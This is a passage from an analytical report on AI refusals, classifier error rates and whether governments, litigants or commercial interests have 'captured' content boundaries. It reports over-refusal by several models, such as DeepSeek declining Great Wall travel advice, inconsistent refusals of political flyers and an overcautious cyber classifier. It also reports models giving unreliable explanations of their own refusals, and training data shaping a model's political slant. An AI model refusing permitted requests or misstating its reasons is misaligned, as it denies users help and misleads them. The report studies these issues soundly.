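T = 1 means that the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. Nobody can observe Y(0) when the model refused, so Kireyev estimates it from similar prompts that the model answered, giving more weight to those it was likely to refuse.

The adjustment changes the result substantially for some models. With Koala 13B, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted effect was only 3 points. People who send risky prompts are often less likely to continue whatever the model does.

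Kireyev calls each combination of a model and a set of conversations a cell. Of 19 cells, 13 had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. Kireyev drew one of the two WildChat samples in the table from general traffic and the other from risky prompts alone, but analyzed only risky prompts from both.

| Model | Conversations | Effect on continuing (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
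| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
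| Koala 13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama 13B, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven cells, refusals clearly made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect. GPT-4o appears twice with quite different estimates, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a group of unusually persistent users.

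The method assumes that when two prompts have the same content and risk score, only chance decides which one the model refuses. A feature the method misses, such as writing style, could affect both the refusal and the user's persistence. In six of the 13 cells, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the estimate, but a weaker one could do so in the other cells. The refusal labels are also imperfect. A second language model gave the same label as the first for 89% of first answers, and when Kireyev used only the second model's labels, the effect for Vicuna 13B was no longer clear. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o held up.

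The people in this study wrote in English on two free research sites, which attract enthusiasts and testers. The study leaves out subscribers to commercial apps and every model released after the middle of 2025. It is also less informative about the strictest models. Llama 2 13B, for example, refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, which left too few answered ones for a good comparison.

Kireyev also did not separate mistaken refusals from correct ones. If someone asks for help with a crime and leaves after a refusal, the safeguard may have worked. Continuing the conversation isn't a sign of satisfaction either, since 58% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. But people who leave, or who ask again without complaining, may never tell the company that it made a mistake. This somewhat supports the hypothesis that companies notice fewer of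 their false flags than of their misses.

### Flags in a million conversations

Neither complaints nor these logs measure how often users break a particular rule. Anthropic's October 2026 analysis put the share of conversations in its consumer app that violated its election rules at about 0.002%.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted conversations. Both rates are invented, and the second would be very good for most classifiers. The table shows the result for a million conversations.

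| Conversations | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate the election rules | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Permitted | 999,980 | about 1,000 | about 998,980 |

As in the earlier self-harm example, nearly all the flags are mistaken: only 18 of about 1,018 are correct, or 1.8%. In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that violate the rule, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

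share of flags that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is this small, the share of correct flags depends mostly on how *f* compares with *b*. Even perfect detection would raise that share only to about 2%. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 55,000 permitted conversations.

The 0.002% figure is uncertain. A count of about five in 250,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 47 violations per million, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 4%. The count also depends on Claude's judgement, because Anthropic produces such figures by having Claude read sampled conversations and answer fixed questions about each one. If Claude wrongly reported a violation in 1 of every 100,000 permitted conversations, two or three of the five would be mistakes unless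 someone checked them. Claude could also have missed real violations, which would make the estimate too low.

### Widening a rare category

If Anthropic widened its election rules so that twice as many conversations violated them, the effect on users would depend on how well the classifier could distinguish the new violations from permitted conversations. In the table, the detection rate stays at 90%.

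| Rules | Violations per million | False positive rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Wider | 40 | 0.1% | 36 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Wider | 40 | 0.2% | 36 | 2,000 | 1.8% |
| Wider | 40 | 0.5% | 36 | 5,000 | 0.7% |

If the false positive rate stays the same, a larger share of the flags is correct. The rate could stay the same if a horizontal expansion adds something distinctive, such as forged ballots. A vertical expansion adds milder cases, which tend to look more like permitted ones. For example, a rule against all personalised campaign messages would require the classifier to distinguish a campaign's tailored letter from an ordinary letter to a neighbour about a candidate. In the third row, the share of correct flags is the same as under the original rules, but the company makes about 55 more mistaken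 flags for each additional violation it catches, and those violations are mild.

A company that looks only at the share of correct flags would see no difference between the first and third rows. It also needs to count the mistaken flags, because each one may affect a user.

### Checking flags a second time

A second check of the flagged conversations can remove most of the mistakes without anyone reading all million conversations. Suppose reviewers examine all 1,018 flags from the original example, confirm 95% of the real violations and wrongly confirm 5% of the permitted conversations. They would confirm about 17 violations and 50 mistakes, so about 25% of the confirmed flags would be correct, compared with 1.8% of the original flags. They would also wrongly reject about one real violation.

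This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's. If the second reviewer is a model trained on the same labels, it may be misled by the same words. If it repeated half of the classifier's mistakes, 500 would remain and only about 3% of the confirmed flags would be correct. Human reviewers would see about 55 permitted conversations for every violation, which may lead them to widen the category, as people without feedback did in Levari's experiments when clear cases became rare.

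Human review can also protect nearly all of the 1,000 people whose permitted conversations are flagged if a flag only prompts someone to consider suspending an account, but it comes too late for them if the classifier blocks answers immediately. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for possible election violations and has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. In an older account of its election work, Anthropic described using human review to audit its automated enforcement. Neither description gives enough detail to work out how many mistaken flags the reviewers correct.

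Appeals are another second check, but they depend on users coming forward. Suppose a company wrongly suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 owners appeal, and 40 win. The 80% success rate describes only the people who appealed, so it does not mean that 80% of all suspensions were wrong. If the company hides the appeal form, it may receive fewer appeals while making just as many mistakes. Appeals are also more practical for a suspended account than for a single refused message, which the user can rephrase in seconds.

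Reviewing a random sample of flags avoids this problem because it includes flags on people who never complain. In the original example, a reviewer who checked 200 of the 1,018 flags would expect to find three or four correct ones. That would show that the great majority were mistaken, but not the exact share.

### Why complaint counts cannot show a trend

The number of complaints depends on how many conversations people have, how often the system wrongly refuses, and how many of the people refused post about it. If use doubles, the rate of mistaken refusals falls by 30%, and people remain equally likely to complain, complaints will rise by 40% even though the system has improved (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). But people might become more willing to post once a forum for such complaints exists, or less willing once they have learned which subjects to avoid.

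The topics users discuss can also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day concerned elections or voting, about ten times the share in the October analysis. If all 1,000 mistaken flags in the example came from conversations about elections, then at the October share the classifier would be wrongly flagging about one in five election conversations. At the same error rate on Election Day, it would make about 10,000 mistaken flags per million conversations. Complaints could then rise sharply with no change in the rules, the threshold or the model.

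Product changes also produce surges in complaints. Rowe and colleagues found that posts grieving for a lost AI companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. There was a smaller rise after Character.AI restricted users under 18. The timing of complaints can therefore help identify a change that upset people, but the size of a surge also depends on how attached they were to what they lost.

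Some of the growth in the Reddit study's data could also come from how Rowe and colleagues chose forums. They picked forums that were full of AI complaints in mid-2026, so they may have missed forums where people complained in early 2025 and later lost interest. Measuring moderation complaints as a share of all harm posts does not fully solve the problem, since that share would shrink if complaints about AI agents grew faster. Rowe and colleagues examine three trends in detail, which concern agents, AI at work and lost companions, so the 24,513 posts about moderation are not evidence that filters became stricter or looser.

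Even with complete logs, a change in the refusal rate can be mistaken for a change in the model. In Kireyev's sample of risky prompts, the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of prompts that month and 25.4% in March 2024. Adding the date to Kireyev's statistical model, which already included each prompt's content and risk score, hardly improved its predictions of refusal. The most likely explanation is that users were sending different prompts.

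Comparing prompts with similar risk scores removes part of this effect. Among the riskiest tenth of prompts, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. This is some evidence that the models became stricter and then somewhat less strict, although prompts with similar scores can still contain very different requests.

A better measure of drift would start with a random sample of real conversations from two dates, including those a filter blocked. Reviewers would judge all of them under one version of the policy and calculate the false positive rate for each subject. Outsiders rarely have the access to do this. In 2026 Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, through a tool meant to protect users' privacy.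 Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Researchers could use a similar project to find out whether Claude had refused requests the policy allows, provided the sample included blocked requests and people checked a share of Claude's answers.

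## Who sets the boundaries, and the evidence of capture

Outsiders can often detect that a boundary has moved, but they rarely learn who moved it or why. The people who can move it inside a company include the policy team, the writers of labelling instructions, and the engineers who train models and choose thresholds. Governments can pass laws, attach conditions to what they buy, or make private requests. Courts can order changes, and litigants can make it expensive for a company to refuse them. A large customer can negotiate an exception in its contract, while outside reviewers can usually only recommend changes.

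### What would count as capture

Capture means setting a boundary to serve a particular party's interest instead of the policy's stated purpose. Showing capture requires evidence that the boundary benefits that party, departs from the stated purpose, and moved because of that party.

Suppose an AI company prohibits "financial harm", and its chatbot starts refusing questions about how to stop gambling. The refusals depart from the rule's purpose, since they save nobody from losing money, and they benefit an online casino that is one of the company's largest customers. These facts don't establish capture, because a badly trained classifier that reacts to the word "gambling" would have the same effect. An email in which the casino asks for the change and the company agrees would be evidence that the casino caused it.

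Influence alone is not capture, since a casino might persuade an AI company with good arguments to stop blocking lawful advertisements. Obeying a law is not capture either, even if the law is bad, because legislatures are entitled to set limits on products. The timing of a rule change is weak evidence of capture, because AI companies change their rules so often that almost any change will come soon after a lawsuit, an election or a big contract.

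This test is hard to meet, and the evidence of cause is usually in internal emails and meeting notes. Failing to show capture is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

### China's rules for generative AI

The Chinese government directs what models may say more openly than any other government discussed here. According to Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measures it issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

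Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. The table shows how often some of the models refused when asked in Chinese.

| Model | Developer's country | Year tested | Refused |
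|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | US | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0% |

The models also differed in accuracy. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. A test that counted only refusals would miss errors like that of one Chinese model, which described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

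Pan and Xu checked two possible explanations other than regulation. If the cause were Chinese-language training data, the models should have refused much less in English. They did refuse less, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the cause were Chinese developers' different customers or weaker technology, their models should also have refused many more of the 30 less sensitive questions than American models did. Those questions covered subjects that the government allows people to discuss, and the difference between the two groups on them was much smaller.

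ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the measures took effect in August 2023. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM came out of a university, which may have made its developers less cautious anyway. Pan and Xu compared different companies' models rather than following one company's model over time, so they say they have not established a cause.

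Better evidence of cause comes from the regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China ran a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025. In its public account of the campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, the agency took credit for companies including 360 becoming more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

Benefit is also clear, because rules against harming the nation's image protect the people who govern it. Departure from the stated purpose is harder to show, because the measures openly state a political purpose, and a model that declines to discuss a dissident serves it. This is state direction, which can do great damage without being capture in the strict sense. Departure would be easier to show if a company gave its users a different reason for the refusals. ChatGLM, for instance, sometimes refused by saying that an AI assistant can provide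 only objective information, which does not explain why it answered other political questions.

Some refusals were not required by any plausible reading of the rules. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. This refusal looks like ordinary over-refusal by a system that reacts to names.

Content limits set for political reasons can also affect users whom the Chinese rules were never meant to govern. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, examined models that Japanese companies had built by retraining Chinese ones, and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. The companies inherited these answers with the models, much as developers inherit category lists, and may never have decided to keep them.

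### Refusals to criticise foreign governments

Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) studied what 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models would say about political figures. They found that models in all three groups sometimes refused to answer or left out information, mostly in ways tailored to each developer's home audience.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which models seem to apply the speech laws of foreign countries. Researchers asked ten models from six developers for protest flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. They sent the requests from Australia, where none of those laws applied. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer countries.

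In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and all five against Thailand's king, but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Anthropic's policy of June 2024, in force when it released that model, prohibited advocacy on any political issue. A blanket ban cannot explain why the model refused only some of the flyers.

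The refusals benefit the leaders concerned and don't match any purpose the companies have published, but evidence of their cause is missing. Gemini 3 Pro refused four of five requests for flyers against Thailand's king, often citing the country's law against insulting the monarch, while Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for political material. If Google had agreed to a Thai government request, one would expect it to affect both models. An accident of training would better explain the difference. The Board also found that models cited general policies against criticising named leaders and then criticised other named leaders, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable.

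Something a model picks up by accident in training could still originate with a government. Osmonbekov also describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-coordinated media in a widely used training dataset. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The experiment measured favourable answers rather than refusals, but it shows how a government could shape a model without contacting its developer.

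The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes that Meta funds the Board, so the Board was evaluating its funder's competitors. But the results also reflected badly on Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for flyers against Xi and all five for flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. The Board used only a few prompts and does not claim to know why the models behaved as they did. It recommends that companies publish the government requests they receive about model output and their responses, as some social media companies do, which would supply much of the missing evidence.

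### The executive order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI", directing federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order affected companies through their sales to the government and did not regulate what other customers could do with a model.

Less than two months later, Anthropic narrowed its ban on political advocacy and attributed the change to user feedback. That explanation is plausible. The order concerned bias in a model's answers and gave Anthropic no obvious reason to let people write campaign speeches, so the timing at most suggests that the order influenced the change.

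Anthropic also tests its models for political balance before each launch. In April 2026 it reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. A model loses marks if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. The test is close to what the order called for, but a model that favoured the administration's views should score badly on it. Anthropic has published the method and the prompts, so outsiders can check whether the test is fair. If a company had changed its boundary to please the government, one sign would be a model that began to criticise the administration's opponents more readily than the administration itself.

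### Contracts with government customers

A government that buys AI can also ask for different rules for itself. Anthropic's June 2024 policy allowed contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The public rules prohibited designing weapons and tracking people without their consent, including for battlefield management, so a military customer would probably have needed such a contract. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar OpenAI term, which forbids national security and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them.

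These clauses benefit both the government customer and the company, which gains a sale. As written, they are consistent with the policy's purpose, because Anthropic's clause requires adequate protection. But the company that wants the contract also decides whether the protection is adequate, and outsiders cannot check that decision without seeing the terms.

The best-documented attempt to change a boundary began with one of these contracts. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeal court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful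 use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. These measures went well beyond cancelling a contract. Judge Rita Lin wrote of the government's evidence that the "record is slim."

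Two courts have since reached different conclusions, partly because they considered different laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the government had made two designations under two statutes.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked one designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Declined to suspend the other |
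| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled against the government and permanently blocked the measures before it |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In November, Morse argued that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

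The government argues that elected officials and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that an army cannot plan properly if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system the army depends on. The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for the two purposes Anthropic prohibited, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have little practical effect on it, though it might still object to them in principle.

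*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes from Lin's ruling that a customer may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but the government may not use unrelated powers to punish the supplier for refusing. By that standard, the demand was ordinary bargaining, but the government's response to the refusal was coercion.

Anthropic kept both restrictions, so this was not capture. If the company had given in, the specific demand and deadline would have made it easy to show who benefited and what caused the change. The dispute would have been over whether the change departed from the policy's purpose of reducing harm. The company could reasonably have dropped a restriction if military law and oversight already served the same purpose, but not merely because a customer threatened it.

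The earlier loosening for national security work is a better candidate for capture than the dispute itself, because in that case the boundary did move to suit a type of customer. Whether it departed from the policy's purpose depends on what safeguards replaced the old restrictions. Hegseth's January instruction also applied to the department's AI contracts in general. Other suppliers may have accepted his wording, and a researcher looking for capture should compare their contracts before and after the instruction.

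### Lawsuits and OpenAI's weapons limits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, coaches people to harm themselves, and helps users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. The states are using a legal approach that won $942 million from Meta, so OpenAI faces a real financial risk. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports that the states also want tougher safeguards. OpenAI replied that it already had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

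Sixteen days later, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT would say about weapons and violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Users of any age will get less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they obtained them, even when the information is available elsewhere online.

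The teenage limits are a deliberate vertical expansion. OpenAI said they apply even when a question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). A 16-year-old who asks how the safety catch on a hunting rifle works will probably get a less useful answer than before. Under the new rule this isn't over-refusal, because OpenAI has chosen to restrict the question. The limits on questions about past attacks also affect historians and journalists, because OpenAI makes no exception based on why someone asks.

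OpenAI had already been tightening these rules for nearly a year, so the states did not necessarily force the change. In December 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reported new model rules for users under 18. In April 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards against violence in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). In July it began to alert parents with linked accounts when it deactivated a teenager's account over violence, and in August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. However, Florida had sued in June, and there were already dozens of private suits, so legal pressure in general may well have contributed even if the October suits did not.

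On present evidence, OpenAI's limits on practical information about weapons do not amount to capture. Their stated purpose is to prevent violence, and they are at least related to that purpose. OpenAI benefits if they reduce its legal exposure, but the same rule can protect both a company and its users. The case for capture would be stronger if internal documents showed that OpenAI's safety staff expected the limits to have no effect on violence and its lawyers wanted them anyway.

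OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which is evidence that some users seem dangerous but not that ordinary answers about weapons helped them. The rule against reconstructing past attacks has a plausible rationale, since an imitator could use a detailed account as a model, but it is weaker when the same details are easy to find online. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Figures on how many harmless questions the new limits block, and how many adults the company's age prediction misclassifies as teenagers, would help people judge whether the expansion is warranted.

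### Commercial interest

A company can also let commercial interests shape its own policy. It might describe a rule that protects its sales as a safety rule, or relax a safety rule that gets in the way of a product.

In *GLOBEBENCH*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) recorded some refusals with an openly commercial side. They tested whether 20 models could predict how software, a game or a business system would respond to an action, which could help developers train AI agents in simulations. Four Claude models refused 3,696 of the requests. Anthropic's service cited restrictions on harmful cyber content in 3,674 cases and terms against reverse engineering or duplicating the model's outputs in the other 22. Claude Fable 5 accounted for 12 of the 22, Fable 5.1 for seven and Opus 5.5 for three.

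Anthropic clearly benefits from such a ban, because a rival that trains on Claude's answers can cheaply copy some of its abilities. The ban may also improve security. A copied model could have Claude's skill at finding software flaws but lack Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic could not suspend the people who misused it. This security argument is strongest for dangerous abilities and weaker when a company wants to train a small model to sort customer complaints. However, a ban limited to dangerous outputs would be difficult to enforce, because models can also learn general abilities from harmless text.

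How Anthropic grants exceptions could help separate the two motives. Its June 2024 policy prohibited only "unauthorized" training on Claude's outputs, so the company could authorize some training. If it regularly allowed safe projects by non-competitors but refused equally safe ones by competitors, the commercial motive would be the better explanation.

The 22 refusals do not show capture of a harm category. Anthropic listed the training ban under abuse of its platform, next to rules about evading bans, and the stated reason for the refusals named the terms. A stronger sign of capture would be a refusal that protected Anthropic's business but was labeled as preventing a cyberattack. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule that out for the 3,674 cyber refusals, because the stated reason gives a policy area and not the text that triggered the refusal. But the pattern fits an overcautious cyber classifier,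 since Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 tasks involving code and only 11 of the 334 games. Patronus AI, the company behind the benchmark, included its own simulation model in the test, but this could hardly have affected reasons that came directly from Anthropic.

Commercial interest can also favour a narrower boundary. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic launched health products in January 2026 while their terms still treated medical uses very cautiously. Anthropic's product helps with prior authorisation, where an insurer approves a treatment before the patient receives it. Ten months later, Anthropic stopped requiring human review for some decisions that are entirely in favour of the person affected. The exemption would probably cover many such approvals, which makes the product more useful to insurers.

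That is a benefit, but the exemption also fits the policy's purpose of protecting the people affected. Anthropic kept healthcare on its high-risk list and still requires review of denials. An exemption for denials would have been much more suspicious, because it would have saved insurers money by removing a protection for patients.

A company may also benefit from leaving a category out. Davidson and colleagues found that xAI's terms had no rule specifically against making sexual images of adults without their consent, at a time when people were using its Grok chatbot to make many such images. This left xAI's written policy weak in this area. xAI may have wanted to attract users, but the missing rule doesn't establish that motive. Anthropic and DeepSeek had no specific rule about consent either, although both prohibited sexually explicit content in general.

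### Outside reviewers and public input

Companies sometimes ask outsiders to help set the boundaries. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with three organisations to review how its models handle freedom of expression: The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University; the Foundation for American Innovation; and the Collective Intelligence Project. A reviewer devoted to free speech is likely to notice over-refusal, which companies may otherwise overlook.

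But reviewers have interests of their own, and the company chooses them. A group that cares mainly about speech may give too little weight to harm, and one that campaigns against a particular harm may give too little weight to speech. Anthropic's announcement included no findings and did not commit the company to following any. Anthropic could show how much influence the reviewers had by publishing their recommendations and identifying the ones it rejected.

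OpenAI also consults experts on health and child development. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* presents this work as part of the company's approach to teenagers. Davidson and colleagues complain that OpenAI has published little about the roughly 300 physicians who advise it, or about how it tested the improvements those physicians endorsed.

The public has had a more direct say in at least one experiment. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a research model on the results. Public input makes it harder for one interested party to dominate, but broad principles still leave the company to decide most borderline cases. Voters who agree that a chatbot should avoid causing harm may disagree about whether it should answer a question about a hunting rifle.

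### What researchers can see and contest

Testing for capture requires access to both the rules and the models. Davidson and colleagues examined how much of the rules researchers can see by comparing the terms of five companies in November 2025. They divided the terms into 15 broad categories. Anthropic's covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. These counts favour Anthropic somewhat, because they started with its terms and drew the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But the terms also differed greatly in detail. Google's were spread over several documents and had only a few specific clauses in each category.

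Critics can't easily show that a company has departed from a vague policy. If the policy prohibits "harmful content" and says little more, the company can justify almost any refusal under it. A detailed policy gives critics something specific to hold the company to, even though it may look more restrictive because it has more rules.

The terms can also prohibit the research that would test them. Psychologists often study emotions and deceive participants, who consent afterwards, and both practices could conflict with Anthropic's rules. Security researchers may have to bypass a model's safeguards to learn how they work, but companies treat this as abuse of their platforms. OpenAI offers review and approval for national security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no link to a procedure for requesting it. A researcher who suspects that a boundary serves the company may therefore need the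 company's permission to investigate.

Davidson and colleagues identify projects that the terms appear to forbid, but they did not interview researchers, so they do not show whether anyone abandoned such a project. Their comparison covers a single date, so it cannot support their claim that terms typically become stricter over time. Anthropic's rules on political writing became less strict.

They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's verification programmes already do something similar for security and biology researchers, but the company decides who qualifies. An addendum would be more useful for detecting capture if it covered researchers whose findings might embarrass the company and if an independent body decided who qualified.
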